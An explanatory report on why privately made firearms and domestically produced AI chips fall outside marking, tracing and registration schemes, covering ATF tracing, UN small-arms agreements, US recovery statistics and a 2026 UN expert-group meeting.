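# Privately made firearms and domestic AI chips outside marking and registration schemes

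## How marking and tracing work, and what falls outside them

A marking and registration scheme lets governments follow a product from the factory onwards. The maker puts a unique number on each item, and the businesses that make, import and sell it keep records under that number. When an item turns up where it should not be, officials read the number and trace it through the records to find where it left legal possession. UN member states have agreed to run such schemes for small arms. Some governments are considering them for AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models.

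A scheme like this covers only the items recorded in it. A privately made firearm, also called a "ghost gun" or "craft-produced weapon", is made outside a licensed factory, for instance on a 3D printer at home. It usually has no serial number and appears in no record. AI chips that a country makes and uses domestically, such as the Chinese company Huawei's Ascend chips, raise a related problem. The maker may number every chip, but the numbers are not in any register shared with other states.

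### One pistol, from the factory to a trace

A US pistol is a convenient example because the United States has published its tracing procedure in some detail. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that licenses gun businesses, runs the country's only tracing centre, and ATF's *National Tracing Center* (2023) describes each step.

A manufacturer must mark a pistol before it leaves the factory. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires the marks to show the manufacturer, the calibre, the model if there is one, and a serial number. The serial number must be on the frame or receiver, the part that houses the working components.

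Every licensed business that handles the pistol enters its manufacturer, model, serial number, type and calibre in an acquisition and disposition record, along with the date it arrived and who supplied it. When the pistol leaves, the business adds the date and the recipient's name. The serial number makes it possible to match the factory's sale entry with the wholesaler's purchase entry, and the wholesaler's sale entry with the shop's purchase entry. Without it, the entries could describe any of thousands of 9 mm pistols. Each business keeps its own records, and Congress has barred ATF since 2012 from spending money to centralise dealers' records, so there is no national list in which to look the pistol up.

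Some years later the police recover the pistol at a crime scene and send ATF a trace request. They have to describe the weapon fully, and this is a common point of failure. An officer who misreads the letter "I" as the numeral "1", for example, is asking about a different gun. ATF finds that about 30% of firearms arrive misidentified, though its staff can correct most of the errors. The problem is probably no smaller across borders. *Technological Developments in Small Arms* (Nicolin, Domit and colleagues, 2026), a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, reports expert estimates that 20–40% of international requests identify the weapon incompletely or incorrectly.

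Once ATF has an accurate description of the gun, it first checks the data it already holds, such as theft reports. If nothing matches, it contacts the manufacturer, who looks up the serial number and names the wholesaler. The wholesaler names the shop, and the shop finds the form the buyer filled in. Each business has 24 hours to answer. According to ATF's *National Tracing Center (NTC) Trace Request*, the agency's 2025 justification for its request form, a successful trace to a buyer involves 3.5 licensed businesses on average, and the average processing time is 9.3 days. Urgent cases go much faster. After the 2022 Independence Day parade shooting in Highland Park, Illinois, a trace of the gun left at the scene identified the original purchaser, and the police arrested him within hours.

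The law requires businesses that close to send their records to ATF, since the records would otherwise be lost. Between 2000 and 2021, ATF used these records to complete 53% of all the requests it received.

ATF's *Fact Sheet* reports nearly 655,000 trace requests for fiscal year 2025. ATF calls a trace complete once it has confirmed the manufacturer or importer, and by that generous definition it completed 84% in 2021. ATF (2026), a leaflet defending the tracing centre's record, reports that roughly 75% of traces give investigators a usable lead. Even a full trace normally stops at the first retail buyer. If that buyer sold the gun privately, no licensed business recorded the sale, and detectives have to find any later owners themselves.

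From 2000 to 2021, ATF excluded about 1.74 million trace requests from further processing. Half of these, some 869,000, were excluded for invalid or inadequate firearm markings. Another 458,000 concerned guns older than the 1968 Act. Most of these older guns presumably came from ordinary factories, but they were made before the Act required guns to be marked and their sales logged, so ATF has no dependable chain of records to follow.

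### What states have agreed

Two UN agreements extend this system across borders. The Programme of Action (PoA) of 2001 contains broad commitments on the illicit trade in small arms and light weapons, covering national laws, stockpile security and trafficking. The United Nations' *International Instrument to Enable States to Identify and Trace* (2005), usually called the International Tracing Instrument (ITI), sets out the details of marking and tracing. States undertake to have every weapon marked at manufacture on a part whose destruction would permanently disable it, so that nobody can discard the marked part and still use the weapon. They also undertake to keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and other records for at least 20, and to answer one another's trace requests. Both agreements are politically but not legally binding. Small Arms Survey's *Connecting the Dots* (2006),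 a history of the negotiations by a Geneva research centre, records that far more states spoke for a legally binding text than against one. The United States opposed it throughout, and the negotiators settled for a political text late on their final evening. A technical expert group that states created in 2024 is now considering how both agreements should deal with newer weapons, including 3D-printed ones.

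Two paragraphs of the ITI matter most for weapons that nobody marked. Paragraph 6 lists five conditions, any one of which makes a weapon "illicit":

- The law of the state where the weapon turns up treats it as illicit.
- Somebody transferred it in breach of a Security Council arms embargo.
- It lacks the marks that the ITI prescribes.
- Somebody made or assembled it without a licence or authorisation from the state where the work took place.
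- Somebody transferred it without a licence or authorisation from a national authority.

Under the ITI's condition on marks, most privately made firearms are illicit because they are unmarked, even in countries that allow people to make guns for their own use. Nicolin and colleagues likewise write in their glossary that manufacture can be illicit under international agreements even if no national law forbids it.

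The ITI defines tracing as the systematic tracking of a weapon from its manufacture or import, through the lines of supply, to the point at which it became illicit. A factory-made pistol may pass through several businesses over many years before that point. An unmarked home-made gun is classed as illicit from the moment it is made, so there is no supply line to trace. The definition suits most illicit small arms, which, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, were legally made or imported and later diverted. It also fits the assumption that Nicolin and colleagues find behind the PoA, that governments would license industrial companies to produce complete weapons.

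Under paragraph 9, states undertake to mark and record every illicit weapon found on their territory, or destroy it, as soon as possible, and to store it securely until then. For a home-made gun, this may be the first official record. If a thief or a corrupt official later takes the gun from the police store, the next force to recover it can use the mark to trace it back there. The mark does not show who made the gun or who carried it before the authorities found it, and the duty does not cover weapons that nobody has found.

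Even when a weapon is well marked, tracing it across borders depends on one state's willingness to answer another. A state may delay, restrict or refuse a reply to protect a criminal investigation, confidential information or national security, but it must explain which ground applies. Nicolin and colleagues name misidentification and frequent unwillingness to trace weapons or respond to requests as key barriers to international tracing.

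### What an AI chip is made of

An AI chip begins on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which a factory prints many copies of the same circuit. The factory then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. The dies that perform calculations are called logic dies. A logic die cannot be much larger than about 850 mm², according to Epoch AI, an AI research organisation. Designers who want more computing power from one device therefore place several dies side by side.

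Logic dies are of little use unless data reaches them quickly. Most leading AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers build by stacking memory dies. The stacks sit right beside the logic dies on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon, that carries thousands of fine copper connections between them. The whole assembly is called the package. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, combines two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks in one package.

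People in the industry use "chip" sometimes for a die and sometimes for a package. A shipment of 100 Blackwell packages contains 200 logic dies and 800 memory stacks, so one official could honestly count 100 chips and another 200. The package is the more natural unit for a register of finished chips, because it is what the customer installs.

AI chips work in large groups. Engineers mount several packages in a computer called a server, which usually shares a tall rack with other servers, and link the racks with fast cables. One of Nvidia's systems puts 72 chips in a single rack, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks. A data centre houses the racks and supplies them with power and cooling. According to Epoch AI, training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of chips, so a single data centre may hold a great many.

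### Checking a whole stock

A trace starts from one item that somebody has found. Reconciliation starts from the other end: it takes everything that should exist and compares it with what inspectors can count. The calculation is the one a shopkeeper does at stocktaking:

opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements = expected closing stock

Retirements are items that the owner has scrapped or destroyed. Suppose a country begins the year with no AI chips. Its factories make 100, its companies import 10 and export 20, and nobody retires any. The expected closing stock is 0 + 100 + 10 − 20 − 0 = 90.

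Inspectors then count the chips. If they find 84, six are unaccounted for. Somebody may have exported or scrapped them without reporting it, the factory may have overstated its output, or the inspectors may have missed a room. If they find 97, the most likely explanation is that somebody made or imported seven chips without reporting them. The sum gives the size and direction of the discrepancy, but finding the cause takes further work.

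A count of exactly 90 does not prove that the chips match the register, because smugglers could have brought in five chips and taken out five others without changing the total. Inspectors who compared the serial numbers on the chips with those in the register would find five unregistered chips and discover that five registered ones were missing.

Comparing the records with the count cannot reveal chips that are missing from both. If a second manufacturer makes 40 chips, reports none of them, and installs them in a building that the inspectors never visit, the expected stock and the inspectors' count both remain 90, but the country has 130 chips.

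The full calculation is not possible for US firearms at the national level. ATF publishes yearly totals for production, imports and exports, but there is no official count of the guns already in private hands or of those that owners scrap. Licensed dealers do something similar for their own shops, since they must report stolen or missing guns to ATF within 48 hours.

### Three ways of being outside

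An item may be outside a marking scheme because its maker never marked it. The maker may also have marked it but kept the records private, so that it appears in no register other states can consult. Or someone may have removed the mark later. ATF uses forensic techniques to identify guns whose serial numbers have been destroyed or altered.

Most privately made firearms were never marked. The procedure that worked for the factory pistol fails at its first step, because the police have no number to send and no manufacturer's record to search. The person who made the gun may be the only one who could say where it came from. UN News' *From Libyan deserts to 3D-printed guns* describes such weapons as near impossible for authorities to trace.

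A chip is unregistered if it appears in no register shared with other states, even if its maker has numbered it. If the chip is numbered, the company presumably knows how many it shipped and to whom, and an outsider who found one could read the number and know whom to ask. Tracing then breaks down later, when the company or its government declines to reply. States that accepted the ITI have agreed that others may ask and that a refusal needs a reason, but a chipmaker outside any scheme has made no such commitment.

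An official has to get hold of a home-made gun to add it to the records, as paragraph 9 presupposes, but might only need to see the company's books to add a numbered chip. Those books could cover hundreds of thousands of chips at once. Until they are added, both the gun and the chip count in a reconciliation as unreported production, like the second manufacturer's 40 chips.

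## Why privately made firearms cannot be traced, and how many are found

To trace a gun, police need a serial number they can read and a business that recorded it. Privately made firearms usually lack one or both, depending on how they were made. Small Arms Survey's *The growing and multifaceted global threat* (2024) sorts these weapons into six kinds. Researchers from the Survey, the Brazilian institute Sou da Paz and UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, wrote the working paper for a UN conference. Their classification is broad, and some of the weapons it covers began as ordinary factory products.

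### Where the trace fails for each kind

The simplest privately made firearms are single-shot guns made largely by hand. Researchers have documented traditional gun-making in every member state of the Economic Community of West African States, and the man who killed the former Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022 used a crude home-made gun. A trace of such a gun fails at the first step because there is no serial number to send. Some regions have tried to register gunsmiths and have them mark their work. The Small Arms Survey paper describes continuing difficulty with this, because the people who drafted such rules mostly had industrial companies in mind.

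More specialised workshops make semi-automatic and automatic weapons. Some of these are counterfeits, which closely copy a real model and carry a real manufacturer's markings. A counterfeit can mislead the police more than an unmarked gun would. When an officer submits the false serial number, the manufacturer may find no record of it, or may find a genuine gun with the same number. In the second case the trace seems to have worked, but it leads to a buyer who had nothing to do with the copy. Nicolin and colleagues note that officers often lack the training to recognise counterfeits.

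Converted weapons are made from less dangerous items, such as alarm pistols that fire only blanks or deactivated guns. The Dutch police seize about 5,000 firearms a year and estimate that 40% of them are converted or modified. In the United Kingdom, according to UNIDIR's *Do not try this at home!* (2025), converted firearms reportedly feature in more shootings than "real" ones. The original item may well carry a maker's name and number, so a trace can begin, but it tends to fail later. Where the law does not treat an alarm pistol as a firearm, the shop may have had no duty to record the buyer. Even a complete sales record ends with a lawful purchase, before the private conversion that made the weapon illicit.

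Other people assemble guns from factory-made parts. These can include a part-finished receiver, which the law in some countries has not counted as a firearm. Small Arms Survey places many of the privately made guns that US police have seized in this group. The trace fails because the part that should carry the main serial number has none. Numbers on other parts can lead investigators to the wrong gun. ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis* describes how some US police forces destroy the receiver of a gun they no longer need and sell the remaining parts, which sometimes bear the same number as the receiver. A gun later built with those parts can therefore carry the number of the gun that the police took apart.

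Tracing fails at the first step for guns made with 3D printers or computer-controlled milling machines, as it does for artisanal ones. These guns are also harder to add to the records later. States that accepted the ITI undertake to mark the illicit weapons they find, but Nicolin and colleagues report that marks on polymer are less durable and easier to destroy than marks on metal. Forensic examiners sometimes cannot recover them.

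Conversion devices are small accessories that make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically. They often turn up on ordinary factory-made pistols. A trace of the pistol may lead to its first buyer, but the device cannot be traced to its maker. US law treats the device as a machine gun even when it isn't fitted to a gun, so ATF counts it as a privately made firearm.

A privately made gun may also change hands several times after it is made. ATF identified the trafficking channel in 299 investigations that involved such guns and began between 2017 and 2021. In 191 of them, a private person was dealing in firearms without a licence. Even if police found the maker, they would therefore often have to reconstruct later sales that no licensed business had recorded.

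### Factory parts and private parts in one gun

Many of these guns combine factory-made and privately made parts, which causes problems for rules that assume a licensed company makes the complete weapon. Some companies now make only components, and Nicolin and colleagues point out that national law can exclude certain components from the definition of a firearm. A company that makes only those components may not need a manufacturing licence or have to number its products or keep records of them. A person can lawfully buy most of a gun and make only the part that the law controls.

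Nicolin and colleagues illustrate this with a pistol that police recovered at a homicide scene. Most of its parts were unregulated, unmarked components, and the remaining part was privately made. It would be hard to say whether the gun came from licensed or unlicensed production, since the answer depends on which part counts under the law.

Modular weapons make tracing harder because their owners can swap the main components, for example to change the calibre. Many companies sell compatible components for popular models, so the police may recover a gun with two or three serial numbers that do not match. They can trace each component only if its number was recorded separately in a register that officials can search by component. Keeping such a register takes a lot of extra work, and Nicolin and colleagues doubt that every country could manage it. States and manufacturers may also disagree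 about which component should carry the main number. In the worst case, criminals can build a completely unmarked gun from components that were each lawful to sell unmarked where they were made.

Organised groups exploit the same gap on a larger scale. *Unregulated Production* (Vecchioni, 2024) includes INTERPOL's account of a group in Ecuador that police broke up in 2022. Its members bought parts from gun shops in Miami, shipped them home hidden in other goods, and made further parts themselves. INTERPOL estimates that they produced five rifles a week, which they distributed to several Latin American countries.

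### What US police have logged

According to ATF's *Privately Made Firearms Updates and New Analysis*, police across the United States recovered and reported 1,629 suspected privately made firearms in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023, a nearly seventeenfold rise. The total for 2017 through 2023 was 92,702. Over the same period, trace requests for all recovered guns rose by 52%, to 515,121.

| Year | Privately made firearms reported | Of these, conversion devices | All trace requests | Privately made share |
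|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | no figure | 337,903 | 0.5% |
| 2018 | 2,648 | no figure | 354,195 | 0.7% |
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 365,937 | 1.6% |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 404,518 | 2.1% |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 460,024 | 4.2% |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 521,559 | 5.2% |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 515,121 | 5.3% |

Each share is ATF's count of privately made firearms divided by its larger total, assuming that total includes them. If it does not, the share for 2023 is 5.1%, so about 5% is a fair figure either way.

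An ATF "trace" of a privately made firearm is normally just a record that police recovered it, whereas a trace of a factory-made pistol is an attempt to find its buyer. In 2023, ATF identified a purchaser for 79.8% of all guns submitted for tracing. Campus Safety Magazine's *What Are Ghost Guns and Are They Being Used in School Shootings?* reports that ATF traced 1% of privately made firearms to an original purchaser between 2017 and 2021. Those few may have had a usable number on a factory-made part.

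The total was flat between 2022 and 2023 because conversion devices roughly doubled, from 2,924 to 5,816, while other items fell 11%, from 24,308 to 21,674. The figures for other items come from subtracting conversion devices from the total, and they are rough because ATF's categories do not quite agree. Its breakdown by type shows only 6,296 machine guns, machine-gun parts and conversion devices for the two years together, fewer than the 8,740 conversion devices in its separate count, probably because officers entered some devices as another type of weapon. The total also includes about 1,700 bare receivers and silencers for those two years, so it is not strictly a count of guns.

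Most of the recoveries have no recorded link to violence. ATF connects the 92,702 recoveries with about 1,692 homicide-related offences, including attempts, and 4,106 other violent crimes, a total equal to about 6% of the number of recoveries. Many of the rest are listed under headings such as possession of a weapon or "firearm under investigation".

### How far the counts can be trusted

Part of the rise comes from better reporting. The United States has roughly 18,000 police agencies, and ATF has spent years teaching their officers to recognise privately made firearms and submit them. An officer who only stored an unmarked pistol as evidence in 2017 might have also submitted it in 2023. ATF attributes the increase to both more guns and greater awareness, but does not estimate how much each contributed. It also thinks police agencies hold many more of these guns that they have never submitted.

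North Dakota shows how uneven the reporting can be. Its police logged 17 privately made firearms in the five years to 2021 and 998 in the next two, which put one of the least populous states ninth in the country. Conversion devices account for 980 of the state's 1,015 entries. A single large seizure, or one agency's decision to start reporting, would explain this better than a sudden statewide rise in gun-making.

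Comparisons with later years will also need care, because in August 2024 ATF changed its online tracing system to make privately made firearms and conversion devices easier to report. If the 2024 and 2025 totals are higher, some of the increase may come from that change.

The seventeenfold rise is still too large to dismiss. Total trace requests grew by only about half, and police seem unlikely to have overlooked 16 in every 17 of these guns in 2017. But the figures cannot separate growth in gun-making from better identification by police, so quoting the full increase as growth in gun-making overstates what ATF found.

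A larger gap is that recovery counts do not show how many privately made firearms exist. Calculating the total would require production figures, and ATF says it is difficult to know how many of these guns are being made, since most go unmarked and unrecorded. If police recovered one in ten of those in circulation in 2023, there were about 275,000. If they recovered one in a hundred, there were about 2.7 million. The recovery rate also varies with how many officers are searching, where they search and whom they stop, so the stock could grow even while the number recovered stays steady.

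### Figures since 2023

The national series in the table stops at 2023, but cities and states have published later figures. The trend in those figures differs by kind of gun.

Guns built from kits appear to be in decline. Everytown (2025), a US gun-control group, collected data from 52 cities and found that recoveries of one leading kit maker's guns fell by 43% between 2022 and 2024. In San Diego County, police recovered 210 privately made firearms in 2023 and 129 in 2024, according to Times of San Diego (2025). Recoveries across California fell in 2022 for the first time in a decade, and by 2023 they were more than 23% below their 2021 peak. The Trace (2024) points out that recoveries of other crime guns in the state fell much more slowly, so a general drop in crime cannot fully explain the decline. Regulation may have contributed, since a federal rule on kits took effect in August 2022,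 when several states were also tightening their own laws.

Recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose over roughly the same period. WUFT's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025), citing Everytown's study, reports that police in 20 cities with five years of data recovered a total of 32 in 2020 and 325 in 2024. In New York City, recoveries rose from 33 in 2023 to 123 in 2024. David Pucino of the Giffords Law Center, another gun-control organisation, told the reporter that growth was fastest where gun laws were strictest. That would make sense if people print guns mainly when they cannot easily buy them.

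Everytown campaigns on the issue, and its data come only from cities that agreed to supply them, so those cities may not represent the country. It used the same 20 cities throughout, so newly added cities did not inflate the trend, but some of the rise may reflect officers getting better at recognising printed guns. The 325 printed guns are also few compared with the tens of thousands of privately made firearms that police report nationally each year, so if printed guns are replacing kits, the change was far from complete in 2024.

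Conversion devices have continued to spread. Everytown counted more than 1,100 recoveries of one common type in 28 cities in 2024. In the 17 cities with a full five-year record, recoveries of that type rose sevenfold from 2020 to 2024.

### Evidence from other countries

Few other governments publish anything comparable. Quebec's forensic laboratory told the Small Arms Survey that 3D-printed guns made up about 1% of the seized firearms it examined in each year from 2016 to 2022, and 14% in 2023. The share for all privately made firearms could be higher, since these figures cover only printed guns. But if the police are more likely to send the laboratory unusual weapons than ordinary ones, printed guns will be over-represented in its figures. The 2023 jump might also reflect one or two large seizures.

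UNIDIR surveyed all UN member states between July 2023 and March 2024 and received replies from 80. Of these, 58 reported that people were using or producing craft-made weapons in their country. According to Vecchioni's write-up of the results, 44 states had encountered craft-made handguns and 38 had encountered shotguns, while only five reported grenade launchers or mortars.

The kinds of gun reported differ by region. Reports of guns made entirely by craft methods came mostly from Africa and from Latin America and the Caribbean, while reports of converted and reactivated weapons came mostly from Europe and other Western states. Guns assembled from parts were particularly common in Latin America and the Caribbean and in Western states. No African state reported a 3D-printed gun, so a policy that dealt only with printers would miss most of what African police forces find.

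The survey recorded only whether such weapons were present, so a country with a handful counts the same as one with thousands. More than half of UN members did not reply, and states with a visible problem may have been more willing to do so. Of the 80 replies, 31 came from Africa and only 11 from the Asia-Pacific region. The figure of 58 is good evidence that the problem exists on every continent, but not of how large it is. ARES's *Small Arms Survey report*, the consultancy's summary of its 2018 study, describes places where craft-made weapons account for most of the guns used in crime, but says their overall number is difficult to estimate.

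UNIDIR's *Mitigating the proliferation of 3D-printed small arms and light weapons* (2026) reports at least 52 documented incidents of extremist "engagement" with printed guns between January 2017 and August 2025, or about one every two months. "Engagement" is a broad term and does not necessarily mean that anyone fired a shot. UNIDIR links the weapons primarily to organised crime and drug and arms trafficking, and still considers them peripheral to the illicit arms problem as a whole.

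### What a laboratory can offer instead of a number

Investigators can still examine an unmarked gun for physical evidence. A 3D printer's nozzle and bed leave small irregularities on the objects it prints, and an examiner can look for the same irregularities in other objects from a suspect's printer. Chemists can compare the polymer in a gun with material from a suspect's home. Ballistic comparison matches the marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. It can link a recovered gun to an earlier shooting, or two shootings to each other, even if the gun has no serial number.

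All of these methods require a second object for comparison. A serial number is useful even when the police have no suspect, because they can use it to find the company to contact. Tool marks become useful only after the police have found a printer to test, and chemical analysis is weaker still if many customers bought the same material. A ballistic match may show how a gun was used, but not who made or sold it. UNIDIR describes polymer analysis, tool-mark analysis and printer identification as "still limited", though helpful to investigators and prosecutors. It expects finer surface measurements and three-dimensional X-ray scans to improve these methods.

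Police often find the maker before they find the guns. ATF describes a Wisconsin case in which investigators already had evidence that a convicted felon was making guns and trading them for drugs. When they searched his basement in November 2021, they found printers, design files and a finished pistol. In a similar Ohio case in 2022, a suspect told investigators that he had sold at least four complete guns and six receivers. Without his statement, police who later recovered one of those guns would have had little reason to connect it with him.

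Some researchers want to mark guns as they are printed. UNIDIR calls one such scheme, the Secure Information Embedding and Extraction framework, a promising development. It would embed a unique fingerprint in each printed object, designed to survive tampering and breakage. An examiner who recovered the fingerprint from a fragment would have something very like a serial number. To trace the gun to a person, the police would also need a record of who owned the printer. UNIDIR has suggested registering or certifying printers as one possible measure, which would extend record-keeping from guns to a machine that most people buy for other purposes.

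## What states have agreed about these weapons at the UN

States negotiate over privately made firearms at the meetings that follow up the PoA and the ITI. They hold a review conference every six years and biennial meetings in between, and each normally ends with an outcome document recording what governments have resolved to do. Like the PoA itself, these documents are not legally binding. States were slow to mention private makers in them, and did so mostly in wording that let each state decide which privately made weapons to treat as illegal.

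### What "effective control" covers

Under the PoA, states undertake to have laws, regulations and administrative procedures that give them "effective control" over the production of small arms within their jurisdiction, and over the export, import, transit and retransfer of these weapons. The aim is to prevent illegal manufacture, trafficking and diversion. States repeated this commitment in the outcome document of the 2024 review conference (United Nations, 2024), and also resolved to make it a crime to manufacture small arms without a licence.

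This wording does not exempt private makers. Somebody who prints a pistol at home is producing a small arm within the state's jurisdiction, just as a factory is. But the PoA's means of control fit private makers poorly. A government knows where a licensed factory is, can inspect its books and can withdraw its licence, so the PoA requires licensed manufacturers to mark new weapons during production. A private maker has no licence to withdraw, probably keeps no books, and may make one gun and stop. The government usually learns of the production only when the police find the gun.

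What counts as "illegal manufacture" depends largely on national law. A government that allows people to make guns for their own use can reasonably say that it controls production and has chosen to permit this kind, while its neighbour may treat the same activity as a serious crime. An INTERPOL officer told a UN meeting in June 2026 that countries differ over what counts as a firearm, a controlled component or illicit manufacture, and that these differences affect whether police can record a seizure, request a trace or link a case to one abroad, according to an automatic transcript (UN Transcripts, 2026).

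### The road to the 2024 conference

The UN discussions began with factory-made weapons. Adedeji Ebo of UNODA reviewed this history for delegates in June 2026 (UN Transcripts, 2026). Government experts examined modular and polymer weapons in 2011, and in 2014 the Secretary-General warned that new technology could affect the ITI. At a second expert meeting in 2015, participants also discussed 3D printing. The chair noted that printers could make working firearms but cost too much for ordinary people. Printers have since become cheap, and Ebo told delegates that the PoA process had moved more slowly than the technology.

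The 2018 review conference addressed the conversion of weapons and the reactivation of deactivated ones. Both practices start with an object that usually came from a factory, so commitments on them do not cover a gun made from scratch. According to IANSA's *Summary of the outcome of the Third Review Conference* (2021), a review by an international network of campaign groups, the contested votes were on two paragraphs that mentioned ammunition and one on the Sustainable Development Goals. States then adopted the whole document unanimously.

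The biennial meetings of 2021 and 2022 did not set up a body to work on the new weapons, though Belgium was arguing for one by 2022. UNODA's *Open-Ended Technical Expert Group (OETEG)* (2026), the official page on the group that states eventually created, lists among its background documents Belgium's working paper and a UN presentation from the same year on marking modular and polymer weapons. General Assembly resolution 77/71, adopted in December 2022, established a fellowship programme that trains officials in small-arms control. The programme could help police identify weapons better, but it placed no new duty on private makers or on the states where they work.

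### What the 2024 outcome document adds

In 2024, states named private production directly. Five paragraphs of the outcome document refer, in nearly the same words, to illicit manufacture, "which may include, pursuant to relevant national laws", weapons that people have illicitly made by craft methods, converted or made in private, or have made through the illicit use of 3D printing.

The formula is useful because it puts these weapons on the agreed agenda, but it is very cautious. Illicit manufacture only "may" include them, depending on national law, and every item repeats the word "illicit". A government that permits home gun-making could accept all five paragraphs without changing its law. In this respect the formula is weaker than the ITI, under which a weapon without the prescribed marks is illicit whatever national law allows.

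Other paragraphs deal with particular parts of the problem:

| Paragraph | Subject | What states resolved to do |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | Illicitly craft-made, converted, privately made and 3D-printed weapons | Take measures against them, as appropriate and consistent with national law |
| 86 | The 3D-printing industry | Discuss with companies how to prevent illicit use without hindering legitimate use |
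| 91 | Modular designs and polymers | Consider the challenges, notably in marking and tracing |
| 94 | Plans, blueprints and design data | Take steps against illicit manufacture that sharing them makes easier |
| 95 | Unauthorised conversion and conversion devices | Share experience and data voluntarily |
| 141 | All materials and manufacturing methods | Reinforce efforts to carry out the ITI's commitments on marking, records and tracing |
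| 142 | Unmarked and inadequately marked weapons | Prohibit their illicit manufacture |

Paragraph 91 covers modular designs and polymers, which are common in ordinary factory-made guns. It does not mention private makers or printers, and it commits states only to "consider" the challenges.

Paragraphs 141 and 142 matter more for an unmarked home-made gun. Paragraph 141 rebuts the argument that the ITI doesn't cover printed guns because its negotiators in 2005 were not thinking of printers. Paragraph 142 comes closest to a general commitment against ghost guns, since it expressly mentions unmarked weapons and omits the wording about national laws. But the introduction to that part of the document includes an instruction to bear in mind states' different constitutional and legal systems, so a reluctant government could cite its own system as a reason not to act.

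### The expert group's mandate

Paragraphs 174 to 178 create the technical expert group, which will recommend how to carry out the PoA and the ITI in light of new technology, "in particular polymer and modular weapons, and firearms produced using 3D printing". Any state can join, and the chair may invite specialists from companies, universities and civil society to brief the group.

The group is to examine the challenges of new technology and its opportunities, such as better ways to mark weapons. It must also look for ways to help countries with less money and expertise. Its mandate on printing extends to parts, components and accessories, so it can consider a printed conversion device as well as a complete gun.

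UNODA called the decision a landmark agreement in its disarmament yearbook, which seems generous given how little meeting time the group received. In resolution 79/40, the General Assembly gave it two or three days in both 2026 and 2028. States are to consider adopting the group's recommendations at the 2028 biennial meeting, and by the 2030 review conference at the latest. The group must agree on its recommendations by consensus, so a single government can block any of them.

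The mandate does not mention hand-made guns or converted weapons, although the same outcome document refers to both repeatedly. The words "in particular" leave the group some room to discuss them, but its panels and meeting time follow the technologies that the mandate names. Cameroon objected to this emphasis when the biennial meeting opened on 1 June 2026 (UN Transcripts, *Programme of Action on Small Arms and Light Weapons*, 2026). Its delegate accepted that printed weapons are hard to mark but called locally handcrafted weapons the most pressing challenge. He or she cited a UNIDIR estimate that they make up 40% of weapons seized in the Sahel and the Great Lakes region. If the estimate is roughly right, much of the problem in Africa could remain even if the group fully succeeds on printed weapons.

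### The first meeting, June 2026

The expert group met in New York on 4 and 5 June 2026, chaired by Michael Imran Kanu, Sierra Leone's ambassador to the UN. Kanu did not yet ask states to negotiate recommendations. He wrote a summary on his own responsibility and read it out on the final afternoon (UN Transcripts, 2026). The summary is not binding, and Kanu said it did not imply consensus among the states. He attributed most of the ideas in it to "some states" and did not indicate how many.

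The summary's discussion of new weapons begins with the ITI's lack of definitions for polymer, modular and 3D-printed weapons. An exchange at the meeting showed why writing these definitions will take time. Rachel Bolton-King, a forensic scientist at Nottingham Trent University, proposed defining a polymer weapon as a firearm with at least one plastic part. The US delegate pointed out that this covers a large and growing number of firearms, and asked which parts the group should focus on. Bolton-King agreed that the definition should probably depend on parts essential to the gun's function. States would then have to agree on which parts are essential, which they had already resolved in 2024 to work towards.

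For modular weapons, some states proposed that each manufacturer designate one primary control component to carry the serial number. National databases would list each gun once, under that number. The manufacturer would also supply a list of the gun's possible calibres and configurations, so that police could recognise it after an owner had changed the barrel. All companies making components for the same model would follow the same marking rules.

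States disagreed about whether the other components need numbers too. Australia reported little or no benefit from secondary markings in more than 20 years of tracing, although it was speaking partly about marks that importers add. Bolton-King gave a counterexample from a recent case, in which a hunter had one receiver and three barrels. If such a hunter fires with one barrel and then fits another, the bullet will not match the gun the police recover, and officials who have recorded only the receiver's number cannot trace the missing barrel. Nigeria wanted permanent marks on essential components, and Brazil described its law, which already requires parts to be marked and registered.

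The summary does not mention how this choice affects private making. If the only recorded number is on a plastic frame, somebody who prints a replacement frame can build a gun with no recorded number. A number on a metal part that is hard to make at home would help the police more. Switzerland came close to this point when it suggested controls on the metal components that many printed guns still need. The United Kingdom said its main risk came from guns that combine printed and metal parts rather than from fully printed guns.

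The group discussed how to mark factory-made polymer frames, which usually hold a small metal tag with the serial number. Belgium said that a larger tag would weaken the frame. The manufacturer it had consulted engraves the number with a laser at the end of assembly, because stamping the finished gun would damage the polymer. But stamping compresses the metal below the visible number, which makes an erased number easier to recover. Bolton-King replied that one US manufacturer stamps its tags before embedding them. The summary describes a compromise, with mechanical marking for the serial number on the core component and lasers or other methods for the remaining marks.

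### Files and blocking software

On 3D printing, the summary reports that some states have made it a crime to distribute, download or possess design files for weapons. Jamaica, Canada and South Korea described such laws, though they differ in what they prohibit. These laws let police act before anybody has made a gun. Germany warned that measures against files alone would not be enough, and argued that measures should cover a file from its design to its final use. It wanted the group to look at machined parts as well as printed ones, particularly parts that modify legally owned guns.

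Another suggestion was software, either in the printer or in the program that prepares a design for printing, that would check the design against known gun parts and block any match. Bolton-King compared it to the way photocopiers block the copying of banknotes. Blocking gun parts would be harder, because designers alter them constantly, while a banknote's design stays fixed for years. Rueben Dass, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, said the software would need continual updates. He thought machine learning might help it recognise new designs, but that it was too early to tell.

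Bolton-King favoured focusing on instruction manuals. Many people can obtain a design file and a printer, but getting the parts to fit and work takes skill, and the manuals supply much of what a beginner lacks. Dass agreed that making the process harder would reduce the risk. The proposal would do less to stop experienced builders, who no longer need the instructions, and governments would still have to persuade or compel websites to remove the manuals.

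Australia argued that controls should not extend to everyday items such as pipes, bolts, screws and springs, because governments cannot regulate them. This is a serious constraint, because Dass described the FGC-9, the printed gun that police seize most often worldwide, as needing only printed parts and unregulated parts from a hardware store.

### How much attention the new weapons deserve

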